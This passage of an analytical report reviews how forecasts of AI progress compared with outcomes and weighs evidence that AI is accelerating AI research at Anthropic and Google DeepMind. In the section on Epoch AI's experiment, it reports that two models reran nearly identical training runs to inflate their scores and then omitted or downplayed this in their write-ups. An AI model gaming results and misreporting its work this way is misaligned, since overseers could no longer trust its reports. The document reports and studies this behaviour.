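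Forecasts were too low again when Steinhardt repeated the contest for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Metaculus's combined forecast and Steinhardt's own predictions came closest to what happened. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters had not.

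The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to the results AI achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

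| Test | What it involves | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal score by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave a 24.6% chance to a result at least as good as the one that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Over many questions, people whose forecasts are neither too high nor too low should average about 50%.

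The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

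Some forecasts about AI were too high. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on a wider range of AI questions, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the site's users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. Prieto warns that some of these measures have little to do with AI progress, such as the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results are little guide to how well people have forecast the faster progress since 2024.

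### The surprises of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

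| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
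| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He did better on time horizons. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he considered this on track. He thinks he may have been too high only on annualised revenue, which is a company's current rate of income extended over a year. He expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

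The largest underestimate was in mathematics. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest such survey up to that time. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI did so about 28 years earlier, with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams mentions followed in November.

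Later forecasts were only slightly closer. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between FrontierMath's problems, which are hard but have known answers, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance in 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

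Forecasters may even have underestimated AI at forecasting. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on its own test, ForecastBench. The medians, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), were 2028, 2030 and 2033. By July several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. The forecasts were also about when AI would beat that score, so matching it does not strictly prove them wrong yet.

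Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 were much closer. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She therefore expected it to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She scored her predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game, earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple visual novel. It had also arguably done one harder task, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though it perhaps couldn't write the paper well. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, even though people she respects had told her in January that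 she was probably too optimistic.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

The best evidence that forecasts are not generally too low comes from a survey the AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. Epoch AI compared the 421 participants' median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

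| Benchmark | What it involves | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in Python code | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

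Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Participants did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even with the right figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many participants assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. Participants also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

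These participants were not typical forecasters. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the organisers recruited them mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Their success therefore suggests that people who took the recent trend seriously could forecast benchmarks well a year ahead, not that the consensus was right. They also had recent information. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a ranking of 413 participants, 275 of whom made their predictions after o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

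*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known work, turned out to be too fast. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI companies automate all coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

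The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons were on pace with what the team's model actually implied, but at only 66% of the pace in a chart the team had published, which contained an error. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each prediction equally, instead of each category, would have given 75% even in February.

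Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay these dates. The dates are also a long extrapolation, because 2025 tested only the early part of the scenario, before AI research is supposed to accelerate sharply. But even if the scenario is somewhat too fast, it could still be closer to the truth than the forecast of the median LEAP expert, who does not expect AGI until 2050.

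Predictions by prominent people have often been premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September and marked four as missed. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said agents would join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code, and Hinton made the forecast about radiologists. The one correct prediction was Yudkowsky's, who bet Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Less famous people made similar mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%.

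The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, so it probably contains more extreme claims than a random sample would. A verdict of "missed" also doesn't distinguish a forecast that was a year early from one that was wrong by decades. Narayanan says AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies by September 2026, so Amodei was early but right about the direction. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

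Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on output and employment so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. That accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the main views, because few people on any side expected AI to change the national statistics by 2026.

### Reading benchmark gains on a logarithmic scale

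Some of the misses have a mathematical explanation. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated the first rise as equal to one from 10% to 12%.

A score cannot keep doubling past 100%, so a better measure over the whole range is the odds, the number of problems a model solves for each one it fails. The next table compares two ways to extend an initial rise from 2% to 4%.

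| Step | Add 2 points each time | Double the odds each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | 57% |
| 8 | 18% | 84% |

The two methods agree at first, then differ by 28 points after five steps. Adding the same number of points at each step will give a forecast that is far too low on any benchmark that starts near zero, even if progress never speeds up. Near the top of the scale, the forecast will be too high instead, because each doubling adds fewer points and an expected jump may not happen.

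The scale also changes how good the 2025 forecasts look. On Cybench, participants expected the odds to double about 1.6 times, but the odds doubled 3.1 times. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 1.5 doublings, but the odds doubled only 0.7 times. Progress in doublings was therefore about twice as fast as expected on Cybench and half as fast on SWE-bench Verified, although the Cybench miss was almost three times as large in points (20 versus 7).

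But the logarithmic scale does not explain everything. On FrontierMath, the odds of a correct answer roughly doubled in 2025, as the score rose from 24% to about 40%. Someone who extended that pace correctly would have expected about 55% by September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. Either progress on that kind of mathematics accelerated, or companies put more effort into it.

### One mistake or many?

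Benchmark questions may exaggerate how wrong forecasters were about AI as a whole. Organisers mostly ask about tests that models still fail, and a score of 2% has much more room to rise than to fall. Companies then have a reason to improve on the tests that people watch, and Epoch AI notes that some employees' whole job is to raise SWE-bench scores. Cotra admits that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

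The misses are also related to each other. If the four results in the 2022 tournament had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities had been sound, an average as low as their 9.7% would occur about once in a thousand tries. If instead all four results had a single cause, so that the superforecasters had in effect made one prediction, it would occur about once in ten. For the experts' 24.6%, the same calculation gives about one in 25 if the results were independent and one in four if they had a single cause. The correct figure must be nearer to the one for a single cause, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores and two of the tests were in mathematics.

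Todd's account of his own errors fits this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the earlier trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued, and this one assumption made his forecasts too low on several questions. Ten misses with one shared cause are much weaker evidence that forecasters are always too low than ten misses with separate causes. They are still good evidence that forecasters got that one thing wrong, and the speed of the trend affects nearly every long-range forecast of capability.

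### Have forecasters corrected?

Long-range forecasts of AI have changed, sometimes by a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts raised their expectations of AI's effect on society, though the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

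Short-range forecasts were still too low in spring 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The institute pointed out that a model had already reached 33%.

Forecasts of time horizons show more clearly what went wrong. On 20 April 2026, the record time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but closer to four months for the most recent models. At four months, the record would exceed six hours by the end of 2026, which is about what Todd predicted. The experts seem to have extended the older trend, or chosen a rate between the two that was close to the older one. On 8 May,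 before the survey closed, METR's result for Mythos was within about 20 minutes of the experts' year-end forecast.

People who follow AI closely have corrected their forecasts more. Todd says he fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Adding the same upward adjustment to everyone's forecasts would therefore be wrong. An adjustment that suits a superforecaster in the LEAP survey could worsen the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which were already too fast in 2025.

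### Test scores and wider change

Forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's benchmark scores may not have underestimated how much AI will change the world, because test problems are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a model clear feedback on separate tasks, while researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many projects at once. A model can therefore beat the human experts' score, as one did in 2025, without being able to take over their jobs.

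Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become more impressive at the speed predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the speed predicted by people with long ones. Revenue is the main exception. It grew faster than almost everyone expected, and customers rarely pay for test scores alone. But the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July equals only about a third of 1% of American output, so revenue could grow much more before the economy looked different.

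The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only modest growth even in the rapid scenario, which is another reason not to carry the correction over. Convincing them that they had underestimated AI capability would therefore not make them expect explosive growth. That would require evidence that they are wrong about how capable AI affects an economy, and the benchmark record provides almost none.

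Skill at forecasting AI capabilities also does not seem to carry over to politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work by the middle of 2026, but the companies still compete with each other. Nardo argues that people made good capability forecasts by extending trends on a logarithmic chart, and that no such chart exists for how governments will respond.

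The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions of the 2022 tournament and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the short-range results don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

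## Is AI already accelerating AI research?

The main views differ most on whether AI is already helping companies build better AI faster. Public models' test scores can show that progress has sped up, but rarely why. AI companies hold the best evidence about the causes and decide how much of it to publish.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's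 systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate very uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for chance variation in the data but not for doubts about the method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

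Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

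METR took no payment from Anthropic, though the company supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic had mixed incentives about how fast its progress should look. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to look fast. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, and its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

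Small differences around 2 therefore matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

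### How a slope becomes a claim about progress

The figure of 1.9 means that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year, they would now rise by 19. Concluding that progress is nearly twice as fast requires assuming that a point represents the same amount of improvement at every level of the scale.

Indices of this kind do make points comparable in one sense. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

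probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On any one question, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. If ten points multiply the odds by four, a model that answers correctly 20% of the time would reach 50% after gaining ten points and 80% after gaining ten more.

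Equal steps in the odds may not be equal steps in what a model can do for its users. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If a point near the top of AECI represented half as much real improvement as a point lower down, the apparent doubling would be no speed-up. If it represented twice as much, progress would be nearly four times as fast.

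The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate. That reading is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

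When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. The other explanation it gives is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined figure is a poor guide to what is happening at Anthropic.

Even a real increase in the slope may not come from AI doing research. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later scores. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. That change began in 2024, when AI could do little research, so a new training method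 was enough to produce it. METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes most of this acceleration, which makes a further doubling more impressive, but another new method could have contributed to that doubling.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. By that guess, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% describes the present, while the slope is an average over a year. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast depends on AI being the main cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that it is.

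Anthropic's figures also suggest that the cause of the acceleration changed over time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that is right, research led by Claude can have contributed almost nothing to the acceleration in the first few months, though Claude could still have helped by writing code for projects that people led.

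The 26% figure is a limited measure. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. Models might also lead many small projects that the company would never have paid people to do, so their share of the work could rise quickly while better models arrived only slightly sooner.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute excludes the compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. The argument uses the Cobb-Douglas formula and sets labour's share at 55%, a figure from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

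If AI multiplies research labour by four and the company also gives its researchers four times the compute, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, so on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If METR's 80% includes the effect of the extra compute, AI's direct share would be 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that this share is less than half.

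This is an inference from what Anthropic had reason to do, and buying enough chips to match a very large gain in labour would be difficult. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the extra compute, since the company would not have wanted so much without AI. But the distinction between labour and compute matters for a forecast, because a better model can supply more labour almost at once, while the company has to find more chips each time it wants to repeat the gain.

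### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

Time horizons are evidence independent of Anthropic's index. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 50% time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

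These results show faster progress across the industry but not what caused it. They also become harder to interpret as the tasks get longer, because METR often has to estimate how long people would take instead of timing them.

Models do less well when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

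Epoch AI tested whether two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked it to invent a better way to train a language model. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

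Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved, on a generous reading, 35% of the human method's gains, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from older techniques. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and leaving out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their scores. Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it at all. Someone would have had to check all their work, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

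Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still could not match its results, so both coming up with a good idea and implementing it were difficult. The test covered one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

The result is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI can speed up a team by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction and catch mistakes. But the result counts against the idea that mid-2026 models could have kept up the faster pace by themselves.

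### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, while the lab's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate.

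| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | METR, using the company's data | The company |
| Pace on the internal index | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Steady |
| Extent of automation | Claude led 26% of research and development in August | 12% of code changes needed no human to steer or contribute |
| Suggested cause of recent gains | Mostly AI | More compute and organisational investment |

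In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a looser meaning than AI doing the research itself.

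The two statements can both be true. As in Lambert's "lossy self-improvement", AI may be supplying the extra research effort that Google needs just to keep its old pace. The index would then rise steadily, though its rise would have slowed without AI. A comparison with the past can therefore miss some of AI's contribution, at Anthropic as well as at Google.

The companies' measures of automation are not directly comparable either. The figure for Claude can include projects it leads under human supervision, but Google's 12% covers only code changes that needed no human steering or contribution. The two companies might be closer than the percentages suggest if both used the same measure.

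Google has also had fewer large models from which to estimate a trend. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was the company's first model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, 23 points more than the previous large model. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to extra compute and investment. With so few models, the estimated trend depends heavily on whether one treats Argon as an exception or as the start of faster progress. More frequent releases since then are not good evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models. Epoch AI interpolates scores between releases to avoid this problem.

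Incentives may also have affected what Google said. A safety report that showed strong acceleration would imply greater risk and more need for precautions, while an executive discussing new products has reason to make the lab's methods sound powerful. But the companies may actually differ. If Anthropic has stronger internal models or uses them more, Google might see the same acceleration some months later.

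### Can researchers tell how much faster they work?

The staff of AI companies often report larger gains than any index shows, such as the twelvefold speed-up at Anthropic. METR has good reason to distrust such figures because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

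Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer holds. In February, METR (2026) reported newer data in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. The true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would have helped most. Such experiments become harder to run as the tools become more useful. The GitHub study that found a 30% rise in releases avoids this problem, but it cannot show how good the releases were.

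The trial still matters because it showed that skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. One likely reason is that they compare AI with the wrong alternative. Suppose a researcher uses AI to produce in a day an analysis that would have taken ten days by hand. Comparing those two times gives a tenfold speed-up, but the real gain could be small if the researcher would otherwise have spent a day on a simpler version that answered the question almost as well.

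METR (2026) found further problems in May when it reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research, so poor surveys can mislead in either direction.

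Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October report by Infobae on the company's securities filing. If both figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months, but nobody has reported a comparable change in the pace of research.

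### What the next year could show

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, though the company redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The public can use time horizons to test whether progress is accelerating. The table shows three illustrative paths from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. The horizon returns to doubling every seven months in the first path and keeps doubling every 3.6 months in the second. In the third, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before.

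| Months later | Return to the old trend | Steady fast trend | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 49 hours | 86 hours | 96 hours |
| 9 | 66 hours | 153 hours | 234 hours |
| 12 | 89 hours | 272 hours | 824 hours |

After six months a return to the old trend should be visible, but a steady fast trend and a compounding one would be too close to tell apart. After a year those two trends would differ by a factor of three, but the test would then require tasks that take a skilled person seven to twenty working weeks, and METR would struggle to find people to do them for comparison. The index may therefore remain important, and METR could repeat its Anthropic assessment with the same method. A ratio that fell back towards 1 would suggest a temporary jump. One that stayed near 2 would suggest a lasting but steady gain, and one that kept rising would suggest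 compounding. Results from a single new model could not settle this, since a whole year of data left an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Data on the growth of Anthropic's research compute would help explain any change in its pace. If the pace kept rising while experiment compute and staff grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation would be much weaker. If compute had to grow as fast as AI labour, progress could still be very fast, but it would depend on how quickly Anthropic could obtain chips. Anthropic would have to publish those figures or let METR do so.

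Comparing automation with progress would test Narayanan's claim that automation does not guarantee progress. Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. If Claude's share of the research rose that far while AECI kept its present slope, automation would be producing much less acceleration than people who predict an intelligence explosion expect. If the slope rose too, and Google's index also began to bend upwards, it would be much harder to attribute the acceleration to a quirk in one company's data.

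Tests of judgement could show whether people are becoming less of a bottleneck. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand their experiment. If models began to match human inventions they had never seen, and to report their failures accurately, they could take over some of the work that now limits the pace. If they kept failing these tests while their coding scores rose, the speed-up would be more likely to level off once AI had taken over the parts of research that a computer can check.

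## Do gains in capability turn into change in the world?

If AI companies are speeding up their own research, they may soon have far more capable models. That alone would not change how most people live and work. Some writers expect very capable AI to transform the world more than agriculture did, while most economists expect it to make the economy grow somewhat faster.

### The case for an unrecognisable future

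Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI usually argues that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years. But in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he argues that AI could change almost everything within 50 years. Earlier inventions could do only some kinds of work, so people who lost their jobs could move to work that machines couldn't do. Newman thinks AI may become the first technology that adapts faster than people, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to.

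Newman imagines this AI alongside robots that can do nearly any physical task, and much better materials and manufacturing. He rates the combination at level 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, the same as the rise of humans. The LEAP experts gave that level an 11% chance by 2040, but Newman allows until about 2075, so his view doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs.

Newman accepts that regulation, politics and other bottlenecks would slow AI at first. To show how AI might get around them, he imagines ten thousand robots landing in 2055 on the asteroid Ceres, where they need no permits and displace no workers. Their numbers double every year. By 2065 there are ten million, and each doubling now takes six months. By 2075 there are ten trillion, along with ten trillion AI minds doing research.

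This scenario requires the robots to make every part of the next robot. If they needed one component from Earth, deliveries of that component would limit their growth. One of Newman's readers objected that today's AI doesn't adapt as he describes, because when a model can't do a task, its user often has to wait for a better model.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large changes much sooner, arguing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years, and that this may begin before 2030. They think this would happen even if AI did not improve its own software and companies stopped adding compute, as long as AI could meaningfully replace human researchers. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as people do, it would do 20% as much a year later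 and four times as much as people the year after that.

### Machines that build more machines

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income about sevenfold in a century. Doing that in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, so a century of progress in a decade would come close to explosive growth if output kept up with technology.

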